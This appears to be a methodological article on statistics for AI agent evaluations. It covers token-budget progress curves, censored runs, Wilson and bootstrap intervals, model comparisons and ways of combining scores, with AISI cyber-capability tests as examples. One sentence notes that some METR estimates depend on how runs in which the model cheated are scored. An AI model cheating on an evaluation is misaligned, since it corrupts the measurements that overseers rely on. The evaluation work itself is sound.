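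The rule that avoids both errors is to carry a run's last stage forward, up to the budget that the run was allowed. Its justification depends on how the run ended:

- A run that *finished* can't go any higher, so carrying its stage forward is exact.
- A run that *gave up* left tokens unspent, so a larger budget wouldn't have changed its result under the same setup. A different prompt might have persuaded the agent to continue, which is one reason to publish the prompt.
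- A run that *ran out of budget* might have gone further. Its line should stop at the limit, because nobody knows where runs 4 to 7 would have been at 200 million tokens.

If a model's curve is still rising at the limit, AISI treats the final score as a lower bound on what the model can do.

Publishing how many runs ended in each way is useful. McFadyen and colleagues did so for several benchmarks, with agents that were told whether each answer was correct and could try again. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, 34% of runs failed, and about two in five of the failed runs had exhausted their token budget. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs, 31% of runs failed, but only about one in a hundred of the failed runs had exhausted their budget. A larger budget could therefore turn many more of the TerminalBench failures into successes.

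Almost all the other failures ended because the evaluators' rule stopped an agent after three or more equivalent answers in a row, so "gave up" is partly the evaluators' decision here. Technical faults belong in a separate category. When a single call to a model took longer than 90 minutes, McFadyen and colleagues reran the whole attempt. That seems right, since carrying forward the stage it had reached would have counted a timeout against the model.

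### Reading a logarithmic budget axis

Token budgets usually appear on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples. The distance from 5 to 10 million tokens is therefore the same as the distance from 50 to 100 million. B's mean rises by 0.3 over both intervals, so its curve has the same slope in each, but the second gain required ten times as many additional tokens per run.

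Cyber tasks seem to follow roughly this pattern. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. Plotted on a logarithmic axis, these results form a straight rising line that can look like steady progress, but on an ordinary axis the line would flatten out.

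The axis also affects what counts as a plateau. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope over the last doubling before the limit:

growth at the limit = [y(limit) − y(limit/2)] / log₁₀ 2,

where y is the score in percent. Dividing by log₁₀ 2, or 0.301, converts the gain into percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and they count anything below 1 point as a plateau. B went from 43.3% of the six stages at 50 million tokens to 48.3% at 100 million, so its growth is about 17 points per tenfold increase. All of it comes from run 10.

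On the 32-step attack, this threshold is very strict for small samples. With ten runs, one extra step by one run adds 0.31 percentage points to the mean, which converts to 1.04 and exceeds the threshold. With five runs, it would convert to about 2.1. McFadyen and colleagues report that the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint did plateau, so none of its runs gained a step between 50 and 100 million tokens. Part of that plateau is due to runs that had already finished and couldn't gain any more steps.

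### Tokens, money and time

Tokens are a convenient axis because evaluators can log them exactly, but evaluators have to say which tokens they count. McFadyen and colleagues count everything the tested model reads and writes, including its hidden reasoning, but exclude the tokens that judges use. Later actions tend to use more tokens because an agent usually rereads its history before each action. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that a limit of 50 actions on SWE-Bench Pro corresponds to about 473,000 tokens and a limit of 250 actions to about 16 million. Five times as many actions therefore use roughly 34 times as many tokens, so a curve plotted against actions can look quite different from one plotted against tokens.

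Plotting progress against dollars is better than plotting it against tokens for showing what someone could afford to do. AISI estimates that a full 100-million-token run of the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another downloadable model. At equal cost, a full GLM-5.2 run is therefore comparable to an Opus run of about 54 million tokens, and a full DeepSeek run to an Opus run of about 1.4 million. If a model's price per token is constant, switching a logarithmic axis from tokens to dollars only shifts the model's curve sideways. AISI used the developers' advertised prices, even though it ran the downloadable models elsewhere. Prices also change, but readers can apply newer ones if token counts are published.

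Elapsed time suits tasks with real deadlines, but it is a poor choice for comparing models because it also depends on the speed of the provider's servers.

AISI and Irregular also recommend a measure called *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It can be calculated for Model B in tokens:

| Limit per run | Tokens used by all ten runs | Runs finished | Tokens per finish |
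|---|---|---|---|
| 26M | 240M | 1 | 240M |
| 46M | 374M | 2 | 187M |
| 80M | 544M | 3 | 181M |
| 100M | 624M | 3 | 208M |

The cost falls at first because a higher limit allows more runs to finish. It then rises because the extra tokens go to runs that are stuck. AISI and Irregular expected this pattern and found it. The limit with the lowest cost is sensible for someone who wants finished tasks cheaply, but an evaluator looking for rare dangerous successes may have good reason to set a higher one.

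### Comparing models at equal budgets

All ten of Model A's runs reached stage 3 within 10 million tokens. Four of them reached stage 4 by 25 million, and no run advanced after that. Model A's mean stage is 3.0 at 10 million tokens and 3.4 from 25 million onwards. An evaluator who gave A 10 million tokens and B 100 million would report a near tie, 3.0 against 2.9, even though A has the higher mean whenever the two models have equal budgets.

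Even when two models get the same budget, the size of that budget can change the result. Neither model finishes a run within 25 million tokens, but within 100 million, B finishes three and A none. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models over a wide range of shared budgets, partly because newer models often gain more from large ones. Readers often can't check whether budgets match, because 42 of the 61 published sources that the researchers reviewed didn't state a token limit.

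Two curves can be compared vertically or horizontally. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI agents, calls these score at fixed expenditure and expenditure at fixed score. A vertical comparison at 50 million tokens gives 3.4 for A and 2.6 for B. A horizontal comparison at a mean score of 3 gives at most 10 million tokens for A and no value for B, because B's mean never gets that high.

All these readings treat the first 10 million tokens of a long run as if they were a run with a 10-million-token limit. METR warns that the two are equivalent only if an agent's behaviour doesn't depend on what it expects to happen later. An agent that knows it has a small budget might skip checks or try a quicker route. METR thinks agents should ideally know their budget, but says it is unclear how much difference this makes. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) describes an experiment on this,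 in which some coding agents see a running count of their remaining tokens and a control group sees an irrelevant log message. Until there is a clear answer for long tasks, a few separate runs at a smaller limit would check the left-hand part of a curve with little compute.

### How many runs have reached a stage

Instead of averaging stages, an evaluator can choose one stage and plot the proportion of runs that have reached it by each budget. For B and stage 6, the line is at zero until 26 million tokens, then rises to 10%, to 20% at 46 million, and to 30% at 80 million. For stage 3 it also ends at 30%, but it gets there by 50 million. These lines don't need weights, and they answer a question that many readers actually have. (At the final budget, the same proportions for every stage give the stepwise results that Hong and colleagues reported for their biology trial.)

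When every run has the same limit, the calculation only requires counting. It is harder when some runs have a lower limit than others, as in AISI's April figure. Suppose runs 6 and 7 had stopped at 30 million tokens, a limit the evaluator had set in advance. Counting them as failures at 100 million tokens would be unfair, and deleting them would waste the data from their first 30 million.

The *Kaplan–Meier* method, from medical statistics, counts each run for as long as the evaluator observed it. At each budget where a run finishes, the method multiplies the share of runs still unfinished by 1 − d/n, where d is the number of runs that finish at that budget and n is the number still under observation just before it.

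1. At 26 million tokens, one of ten runs finishes. The unfinished share is 9/10, or 0.90.
2. At 30 million, runs 6 and 7 leave the count, so seven unfinished runs remain.
3. At 46 million, one of the seven finishes. The share falls to 0.90 × 6/7 = 0.77.
4. At 80 million, one of the remaining six finishes, and the share falls to 0.77 × 5/6 = 0.64.

The estimated completion rate at 100 million tokens is therefore 36%. Treating the two short runs as failures would give 30%, and deleting them would give 37.5%. The method assumes that, after they stopped, those runs would have done about as well as the others. This assumption is reasonable if the evaluator set the limits in advance, but not if someone stopped the runs that looked hopeless.

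Runs that gave up, by contrast, stay in the count of unfinished runs up to the limit they were allowed, because they could have continued to that limit and will never finish. If an analyst removes them at the point where they gave up, as if the evaluator had stopped watching, B's original data give a completion rate of 42% at 100 million tokens, when the true share is 30%. This is the same mistake as dropping them from the mean, and an analyst using standard survival software will make it by labeling every early ending as a cut-off.

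*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) handles the equivalent problem for mathematics questions. It treats correct and incorrect answers as competing events, where each rules out the other, and counts only responses that reach the token limit as cut off. It also explains that accuracy among completed answers is a poor summary because the set of completed answers changes with the budget. One of its examples has three attempts at the same question. The first gave a correct answer after 1,478 tokens, the second a wrong one after 3,032, and the third was still calculating at the limit of 4,096. Accuracy among completed answers is 100% at a budget of 2,000 tokens and 50% at 4,000, but the share of attempts with a correct answer is one third at both.

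The area under the curve can also summarize the runs in a single number. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies Kaplan–Meier curves to agents that could act for up to 20 steps before committing to a claim, and reports the area under each curve. This area is the average number of steps before the claim, counting runs that never made one as 20. For B, the area is the average number of tokens spent without finishing, up to 100 million. It comes to 85 million, since seven of the ten runs count as 100 million. Averaging only the three finished runs would give 51 million and make B look much faster than it is.

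### Stacked bands

A stacked chart shows every stage at once. At each budget, the evaluator divides a column of fixed height according to the share of runs at each stage. Model B's chart would have these bands:

| B's runs at | 5M | 10M | 25M | 50M | 100M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 90% | 60% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Stage 2 | 10% | 40% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Stages 3 to 5 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
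| Stage 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 30% |

The third band is almost empty throughout, because B's runs either stop before stage 3 or pass through the middle stages and finish. Readers can also use the separate stage bands to work out the mean, the median and the completion rate at any budget.

Evaluators can also split each band by whether the model has quit or is still working. At 50 million tokens, the model has quit all the runs at stage 1 (30% of the total) but is still working in those at stage 2 (40%), so only the stage 2 runs could benefit from more tokens. The chart doesn't show which runs moved between bands. With ten runs per model, a chart with a thin line for each run is just as readable and does show this.

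Thirty-two bands would be too many to read, but the nine labelled groups of steps in AISI's network attack would work well. UK AISI / CAISI already publish something similar for ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks in which a model tries to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Their table counts the tasks in which each model reached each milestone. The leading models reached the most serious milestone in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did not reach it in any.

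## Reporting uncertainty

The shaded band around a progress curve can mean different things even within one publication. In AISI's May 2026 post on the pace of cyber capability, the band for the 32-step attack shows the min–max range. On a chart of the length of task that models can complete, the bands contain the middle 50% and 95% of 1,000 bootstrap resamples (a simulation method explained below). More runs would usually narrow the bootstrap bands, but not the min–max range.

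### Five kinds of band

A band around an average usually shows one of five things. For Models A and B at their full budget, they are:

| Band | Model A (mean 3.4) | Model B (mean 2.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Min–max range | 3 to 4 | 1 to 6 |
| Mean ± one standard deviation | 2.9 to 3.9 | 0.7 to 5.1 |
| Mean ± one standard error | 3.2 to 3.6 | 2.2 to 3.6 |
| 95% confidence interval | 3.0 to 3.8 | 1.3 to 4.5 |
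| 95% credible interval | 2.6 to 3.8 | 2.0 to 3.9 |

The *standard deviation* describes how much single runs differ from each other. For N runs with stages S₁ to S_N and mean m, it is

s = √[ Σ(Sᵢ − m)² / (N − 1) ],

which is 0.52 for A and 2.18 for B. More runs make this estimate more accurate but don't tend to shrink it.

The *standard error* is s/√N, or 0.16 for A and 0.69 for B. It describes how much the average would typically vary if the evaluator repeated the whole set of ten runs. The range within one standard error of the measured average contains the true average only about two thirds of the time.

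The *confidence interval* in the table is m ± t × s/√N. The multiplier t is 2.26 for ten runs and falls towards 1.96 as the number of runs grows, because s becomes a more precise estimate. If evaluators repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average.

A *credible interval* has a 95% probability of containing the true average, given the runs and a starting assumption called a prior. The prior here is equivalent to seven imaginary runs, one ending at each stage from 0 to 6. With only ten real runs, it supplies 7/17 of the weight, even though statisticians call such a flat prior uninformative. That weight is why B's credible interval is so much narrower than its confidence interval.

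According to the author checklist in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026), researchers should state whether an error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error, and should avoid symmetric bars that extend to impossible values. On a scale from 0 to 6, a bar extending two standard deviations on each side of B's mean would run from −1.5 to 7.3.

### Why the min–max range widens

Suppose a model finishes 30% of its runs. The upper edge of its min–max band reaches the last stage if at least one of N runs finishes, which has a probability of 1 − 0.7ᴺ. For the same model, that probability is 66% with three runs and 97% with ten.

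The next table assumes that B's true chances of ending at stages 1, 2 and 6 are 30%, 40% and 30%, as in its ten runs. For the confidence interval, it keeps the standard deviation at 2.18.

| Runs | Chance that the band touches the top | Average width of the min–max band | Width of the 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66% | 3.2 stages | 10.8 stages |
| 10 | 97% | 4.9 stages | 3.1 stages |
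| 30 | over 99.9% | 5.0 stages | 1.6 stages |

With three runs, the confidence interval is wider than the whole scale, so the average is nearly worthless. Yet the min–max band is narrowest with so few runs, which makes the result look most precise. Min–max bands based on different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable.

The min–max range shows what the model has done at least once. It also helps predict the next run. If ten runs and an eleventh are independent attempts under the same conditions, each is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the eleventh beats all of the first ten is at most 1 in 11. An evaluator worried about rare successes may find the range more useful than an interval for the mean.

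### Error bars for large and small evaluations

The recent debate about error bars in AI evaluation largely starts with Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen set of questions. The test score then estimates the model's score on the larger set, with an ordinary standard error, and the 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For pass/fail results this becomes

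p ± 1.96 √[ p(1 − p)/N ],

where p is the observed success rate. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations follow a roughly normal distribution. In one of Miller's examples, detecting a three-point difference between two models takes about 969 questions, so this approach suits large question sets.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, agreed that evaluations need error bars but objected to using this formula for small evaluations. They simulated 80,000 pass/fail evaluations with known success rates and between 3 and 100 questions each, then measured the *coverage* of each kind of interval, which is how often it contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the usual formula's nominal 95% intervals had 92.5% coverage, and coverage was lower with fewer questions.

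With ten runs and a true completion rate of 30%, the usual formula gives an interval containing 30% when two to six runs finish, which happens 84% of the time. The *Wilson interval*, one of the alternatives Bowyer and colleagues recommend, contains 30% when one to five runs finish, which happens 92% of the time.

The Wilson interval contains every rate that is within 1.96 of its own standard errors from the observed one. With z = 1.96,

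centre = (p + z²/2N) / (1 + z²/N)

half-width = z/(1 + z²/N) × √[ p(1 − p)/N + z²/4N² ].

B finished 3 of its 10 runs. The interval is centred on 35.6% with a half-width of 24.8 percentage points, so it runs from 11% to 60%. The usual formula gives 2% to 58%.

These criticisms concern pass/fail data and the 1.96 multiplier, so they don't show that the t-interval for B's average stage is bad. With ten runs and the 30%, 40% and 30% chances assumed above, that interval contains the true average about 95% of the time. But more than half of its misses come from samples in which no run finishes. All ten runs are then at stage 1 or 2, which makes the interval narrow and much too low.

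### No successes in ten runs

Model A completed none of its ten runs. The usual formula gives 0% ± 0%, but ten failures don't prove that A can never succeed. A better method is to find the completion rates that would make ten failures unlikely. If A's true completion rate were r, it would fail ten times with probability (1 − r)¹⁰. This probability falls to 5% when r is about 26%, which is the one-sided 95% upper limit. The two-sided Wilson interval has an upper limit of 28%.

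A's interval for the average stage may also be too narrow. If A would finish 20% of its runs and otherwise behave as it did in the test, its true average would be 3.9, above the interval's upper limit of 3.8. Yet it would still have an 11% chance of finishing none of ten runs. The t-interval reflects only the variation in the observed runs, so it leaves out the effect of a rare finish that didn't occur in them.

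By the same calculation, ruling out a 10% completion rate at 95% confidence takes 29 consecutive failures, ruling out 5% takes 59, and ruling out 1% takes 299. An evaluator who wants to claim that a model can't do something dangerous will usually need far more than ten runs, or evidence of another kind.

### The bootstrap

The *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by treating the observed runs as if they were the whole population. For B, the procedure is:

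1. Draw ten runs from B's ten at random, putting each back after drawing it. Some runs will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate the average stage of the drawn runs.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

The bootstrap interval for B is 1.7 to 4.3, narrower than the t-interval of 1.3 to 4.5. The bootstrap doesn't need a formula for the statistic's standard error, so it works for medians, areas under curves and other summaries that have no simple formula.

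Bootstrapping fails completely for A's completion rate because every resample of ten failures contains ten failures, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. For B's completion rate it gives 0% to 60%, and the lower end can't be right because B has already finished three runs. One repair, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) proposes for grouped data, is to add an imaginary observation before resampling. Adding one imaginary finished run to A's ten gives an interval from 0% to 27%. This interval is sensible, but its upper limit comes entirely from the imaginary run, so the Wilson interval is easier to defend.

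Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals from small samples contain the true value less often than their stated confidence level implies, and later simulations showed the same problem. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, strongly advises against using them with fewer than 100 items. In one demonstration, Arawjo ran eight prompts on 120 support tickets, then repeatedly drew 20 of the tickets to imitate a small evaluation. The standard bootstrap interval for the difference between two prompts contained the difference measured on all 120 tickets in only 88% of draws. A version intended to be more accurate did so in 82%.

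Even after a correction for comparing 28 pairs of prompts, at least one of the 28 bootstrap intervals was wrong in about 90% of draws. With the intervals that Arawjo recommends, this happened in 0.6% of draws. But evaluators still need enough data to tell prompts apart. With 20 tickets, the recommended intervals ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of draws, compared with 97% with 80 tickets.

### Repeated runs and new tasks

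All the intervals so far describe what would happen if the same model attempted the same task again. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from how well an agent performs across different tasks. Repeated runs on one task can't be used to estimate performance across tasks, because they contain no information about how much tasks differ.

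The variance of an average over n tasks, with K runs each, has two parts:

variance = (V + W/K) / n,

where V is the variance of the true success rates between tasks and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. Repeating runs reduces only W/K, while adding tasks reduces both parts. In an example from Miller, success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. An evaluator with 100 runs to spend then gets the following standard errors for the success rate on tasks in general:

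| Tasks × runs per task | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 29 percentage points |
| 10 × 10 | 10 percentage points |
| 100 × 1 | 5 percentage points |

Treating the 100 runs as independent samples of tasks would give about 5 points in every row. Real agent tasks may be more lopsided than this. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) gave four models 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants, with about ten runs per task. On most tasks a model either always passed or always failed, so the extra runs added little information.

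The *hierarchical bootstrap* accounts for both levels. It first draws tasks at random with replacement, then draws runs within each chosen task. AISI's task-length chart uses this method. If an evaluation has only one task, the first step always picks that task, so the method becomes an ordinary bootstrap of its runs. The result then leaves out differences between tasks, and the output doesn't indicate this. A similar problem limits AISI's estimates for long tasks, which depend on only six tasks of eight hours or more. Resampling those six can't show how a model would do on a kind of long task that isn't among them.

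Evaluators also have to decide which levels to resample. D'Oro and colleagues resample the tasks within each of 15 phone apps but not the apps, because they chose the apps deliberately. Their interval therefore applies only to those 15 apps.

Milestone results within a run aren't independent. Ten runs on six milestones produce 60 pass/fail marks, and treating them as 60 independent observations would give a standard error of about 0.39 stages for both A and B. The correct figures are 0.16 for A and 0.69 for B. Miller found the same kind of error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, where allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error.

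Even repeated runs of one task may not be independent. Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more than simple pass/fail sampling predicts, especially with agents. If a model's success rate changes from day to day, perhaps because the provider has altered something, ten runs from one afternoon will give an interval that is too narrow.

### Ten expensive runs

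Researchers disagree about what to do with very small samples. Arawjo's evalstats package automatically chooses a suitable interval or test, but reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Luettgau and colleagues at AISI built their HiBayES package partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. D'Oro and colleagues use Wilson intervals with as few as three runs.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Arawjo needed a general cutoff for a tool that also tests differences between many models, and says the cutoff of 15 is only loosely based on simulations. A Wilson interval for a single completion rate is still reasonable below 15, though it can be very wide. With three failures in three runs, it extends from 0% to 56%.

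HiBayES gets more from small samples by *partial pooling*. It estimates a success rate for every task but pulls each estimate towards the average of similar tasks, more strongly when a task has little data. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared this approach with a bootstrap of whole groups of results. Partial pooling's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times more stable as the amount of data changed. The models in that comparison are part of HiBayES, so an independent test would be useful. Pooling also needs other tasks to draw on, so it would add little beyond the prior for A and B on their single task.

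With ten runs on one task, the most useful result to publish is the stage each run reached. The next most useful is a Wilson interval for the completion rate, which is more trustworthy than any interval for the average because it still gives a reasonable range when no runs or all runs succeed.

Ten runs can also be enough to show a large difference. All of A's runs reached stage 3, but only three of B's did. The Wilson intervals are 72% to 100% for A and 11% to 60% for B, so A almost certainly reaches that stage more reliably. An evaluator who picked stage 3 after seeing the results should correct for having six stages to choose from. Fisher's exact test, a cautious test for small counts, gives a P value of 0.003, which is still below 0.02 after multiplying by six.

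A fixed number of runs may also be less necessary than it seems, because Pilditch's stopping rules can help evaluators decide when further runs are worth paying for. AISI estimated that a full Opus 4.6 run of the network attack costs about $85, so 29 runs would cost around $2,500. That is modest for a government assessment of a dangerous capability, but the 299 runs needed to rule out a 1% completion rate would cost about $25,000. If the claim concerns tasks in general, the money is better spent on new tasks.

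### Comparing two models

Readers often compare models by checking whether their bands overlap, which can mislead even if the bands are confidence intervals. Suppose Model C had reached stage 3 in eight of its ten runs instead of six. Its average would be 2.8, with an interval from 2.5 to 3.1 that overlaps A's interval of 3.0 to 3.8. But the interval for the difference between the two averages would be 0.2 to 1.0, which excludes zero, so the data would still favour A.

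This happens because random errors in two independent averages partly cancel. The standard error of a difference is

√(SE_A² + SE_B²),

which is less than the sum of the two standard errors. For A and B it is √(0.16² + 0.69²) = 0.71. A leads by 0.5, and with a multiplier of 2.23 the 95% interval for the lead runs from −1.1 to 2.1. The runs are therefore compatible with B being a full stage ahead and with A being two stages ahead.

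Luettgau and colleagues recommend treating two models as different if their credible intervals don't overlap, and as equivalent in performance if one interval lies entirely inside the other. The first criterion is reasonable, if cautious, but the second is a mistake. Model A's interval lies inside model B's, so the two would count as equivalent even though the data can't exclude a two-stage difference. The second criterion also makes equivalence easier to claim when one model has had too few runs. To support a claim of equivalence, an evaluator should choose in advance the largest difference that wouldn't matter, then check that the interval for the difference between the models contains only smaller differences, in either direction.

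Completion rates need a different calculation. Bowyer and colleagues mention a method by Newcombe that combines the distances from each observed rate to its Wilson limits. B's completion rate is 30 points higher than A's, and the lower limit of the difference is

30 − √[ (30 − 11)² + (28 − 0)² ] ≈ −4.

The upper limit is 60. The result suggests that B finishes more often, but it doesn't quite rule out that there is no difference. A Bayesian calculation with flat priors gives a 95% probability that B's true rate is higher. Both statements fit the data, and an evaluator could honestly report either one along with its method.

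When two models attempt the same tasks, it is better to take the difference between their scores on each task and calculate the standard error of those differences. This removes the variation that comes from some tasks being hard for both models. In one of Miller's examples, where the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, it reduces the variance by a third without extra runs.

### Uncertainty that the interval leaves out

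A confidence interval treats the marks, the setup and the list of milestones as given. Changing any of these can move a score more than random variation between runs does.

If the grader wrongly credited one of B's three finishes, B's corrected completion rate would be 20%, with an interval from 6% to 51%. Adding runs doesn't correct a grader that favours one model. In a simulated example from Arawjo, a language model scored two versions of a writing tool on 60 items. Its marks agreed well with a person's, but it favoured long answers. It scored the version designed for plainer writing 0.08 points worse out of 25, with an interval from −1.15 to 0.98. Arawjo's package then used human marks on 15 randomly chosen items per version to estimate and correct this bias. After this correction, the plainer version was 1.43 points better, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

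Prediction-powered inference can account for judge error in the interval. It requires human marks on a random sample of items not used to tune the judge. With ten runs, it would be simpler for people to mark them all.

The token budget matters just as much, since B's average rose from 1.9 at 25 million tokens to 2.9 at 100 million. Evaluators can't predict that increase from an interval calculated at the lower budget. Prompts and tools pose a similar problem because a better setup might raise the same model's score. AISI published a protocol for experiments on this in July 2025. An evaluator can measure part of the effect by repeating the test with a few different setups, but can't put a limit on what an untried setup would achieve.

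The score also depends on how the milestones are defined. Splitting stage 5 into three parts lowered A's score by 14 percentage points, although its confidence interval extends only about six points on either side. Rules about what counts as a success also affect scores, and some of METR's estimates depend on how it scores runs in which the model cheated. The best way to handle such choices is to recalculate the score under each reasonable alternative and publish the results next to the confidence interval.

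### A caption for Models A and B

A caption for a progress curve needs to define the confidence band and give the figures that the band can't show. Evaluators usually calculate a 95% band separately at each budget, so the chance that it contains the whole true curve is below 95%. At 10 million tokens, all ten of A's runs were at stage 3, so the t-interval has zero width even though another run could be at a different stage.

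A caption for the two models could read:

> **Average stage reached on one six-stage task, by tokens used.** Each line is the mean of 10 runs, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. Runs that ended early are counted at the last stage they reached. The shading is a 95% t-interval for the mean at each budget, not the range of the runs; where it disappears, all ten runs were at the same stage. At the limit, Model A averaged 3.4 (3.0 to 3.8) and Model B 2.9 (1.3 to 4.5). The difference was 0.5 (−1.1 to 2.1). Model A finished the task in 0 of 10 runs (95% Wilson interval 0% to 28%) and Model B in 3 of 10 (11% to 60%). The intervals cover only variation between runs of this task with one prompt and one set of tools, not grading errors, other budgets, other tasks or other ways of dividing the task into stages.

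## Combining scores across tasks and domains

Most benchmarks contain many tasks, which rarely have the same number of milestones. Suppose Models A and B also attempt a task from another field, with only two milestones. Over ten runs, A averages 1.0 milestones and B averages 1.4. There are at least two ways to combine these results with the earlier ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original task, six milestones | 3.4 (56.7%) | 2.9 (48.3%) |
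| New task, two milestones | 1.0 (50.0%) | 1.4 (70.0%) |
| Average of the two percentages | 53.3% | 59.2% |
| All eight milestones pooled | 55.0% | 53.8% |

B leads when we average the task percentages, but pooling all the milestones puts A ahead. Pooling gives the original task three times the weight of the new one only because someone divided it into three times as many milestones. Averaging the percentages avoids this and is usually the better default, although it gives a ten-minute task as much weight as a ten-hour one.

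### Milestones that contain several checks

The same choice comes up within a single task when its milestones contain smaller checks. KNOWS, the benchmark in *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, has 110 tasks in which an agent researches a subject on the live web and turns the results into a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. Each task has four to nine checkpoints, which consist of evaluation steps such as checking whether a slide has its citation in the lower left corner. A whole task has 9 to 70 of these steps.

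Suppose a task has C checkpoints, and the agent gets kⱼ of the nⱼ steps in checkpoint j right. KNOWS calculates four scores for the task and averages each of them over all tasks:

- The *success rate* is 1 if every step in the task is correct, and 0 otherwise.
- *Average successful checkpoints* is the share of checkpoints in which every step is correct.
- The *average checkpoint fraction* is (1/C) × Σ kⱼ/nⱼ, the share of correct steps in each checkpoint, averaged over the checkpoints.
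- The *step fraction* is Σ kⱼ / Σ nⱼ, the share of correct steps in the whole task.

Take a task with one checkpoint of two steps, both correct, and another of eight steps, four of them correct.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Four steps are wrong | 0 |
| Average successful checkpoints | (1 + 0)/2 | 0.50 |
| Average checkpoint fraction | (2/2 + 4/8)/2 | 0.75 |
| Step fraction | (2 + 4)/(2 + 8) | 0.60 |

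The last two results differ because the steps are weighted differently. In the average checkpoint fraction, a step in the small checkpoint counts for 1/4 and a step in the large one counts for 1/16. In the step fraction, every step counts for 1/10.

The step fraction isn't always the loosest of the three partial scores, although the paper's strictest-to-loosest list puts it last. Average successful checkpoints can never exceed the average checkpoint fraction, but the step fraction can be higher or lower than either. If the agent in the example had got all eight steps of the large checkpoint wrong, its step fraction would be 0.2 and its average successful checkpoints would still be 0.5. In the published results, the step fraction is below the average checkpoint fraction for all seven configurations, so agents tended to get a smaller share of the steps right in larger checkpoints.

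The best configuration was Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, running on Claude Opus 4.7. Over the same 110 attempts, its average checkpoint fraction was 70.0%, its step fraction was 64.7%, and its average successful checkpoints score was 35.4%. It fully succeeded on three tasks (2.7%), all of them document tasks.

The researchers called one of Comet's partly successful slide decks practically unusable, although its step fraction was 0.59 and its average checkpoint fraction was 0.54. Its score for average successful checkpoints was 0.14, which fits that judgement much better. People would have to rate many artefacts to find out whether this holds in general.

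Strict scores are also more sensitive to grading errors. The programs that grade KNOWS matched an expert's judgement on 82 of 100 sampled steps. If a program wrongly failed 5% of correct steps at random, a flawless artefact with 24 steps would pass all of them 29% of the time. The success rates in KNOWS may therefore be somewhat too low, but grading errors are unlikely to explain most of the failures, since even the best agent failed about a third of the steps.

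### How far strength can offset weakness

All the averages so far let a high score in one domain make up for a low score in another. Evaluators can limit this by choosing a different rule:

- The *arithmetic mean*, (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n, allows full compensation. Ten points gained in one domain always make up for ten points lost in another.
- The *geometric mean*, (x₁ × … × xₙ)^(1/n), allows less. If one score halves, another has to double.
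- The *minimum* is the lowest of the scores and allows none.

A model that scores 20% in one domain and 80% in another has an arithmetic mean of 50%, a geometric mean of 40% and a minimum of 20%. If the weaker score falls to 19%, the stronger score has to rise by 1 point to keep the arithmetic mean at 50%, or by 4.2 points to keep the geometric mean at 40%. Raising the stronger score cannot bring the minimum back to 20%.

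For Models A and B on their two tasks, the rules disagree about the winner:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 53.3% | 59.2% |
| Geometric mean | 53.2% | 58.2% |
| Minimum | 50.0% | 48.3% |

The right rule for combining scores depends on how people will use the system. If they can give each job to whichever model does it best, they hardly need a combined score. The arithmetic mean suits someone who will use one model for many separate jobs. The minimum is more accurate when a single job needs every ability. In a slide deck, for example, good research doesn't make up for an unreadable layout.

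The geometric mean depends on where zero is set. Suppose one model passes 1 of 10 milestones in one domain and 9 of 10 in another, while a second model averages 3.5 in both. Their geometric means are 3 and 3.5. If the evaluator adds five easy milestones to each domain and both models always pass them, the means become 9.2 and 8.5 out of 15, and the order reverses. The arithmetic mean favours the uneven model by 1.5 milestones both before and after the change. A single zero also makes the whole geometric mean zero, so Comet's success rates of 12% on documents and 0% on the other two types would score the same as no successes at all.

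The minimum score across domains is sensitive to chance. If a model had a true completion rate of 50% in each of nine domains and was tested with ten runs in each, its lowest score would average about 27%. Adding domains would lower that average further, even if the model were equally good at all of them.

Sometimes the rule matters less than the results behind it. KNOWS tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 with screenshots in the same harness, the software that connects a model to the browser. Their average checkpoint fractions were:

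| | Documents | Spreadsheets | Slides | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 44.9% | 50.1% | 51.7% | 48.9% | 48.8% | 44.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.3% | 28.8% | 54.8% | 43.6% | 42.1% | 28.8% |

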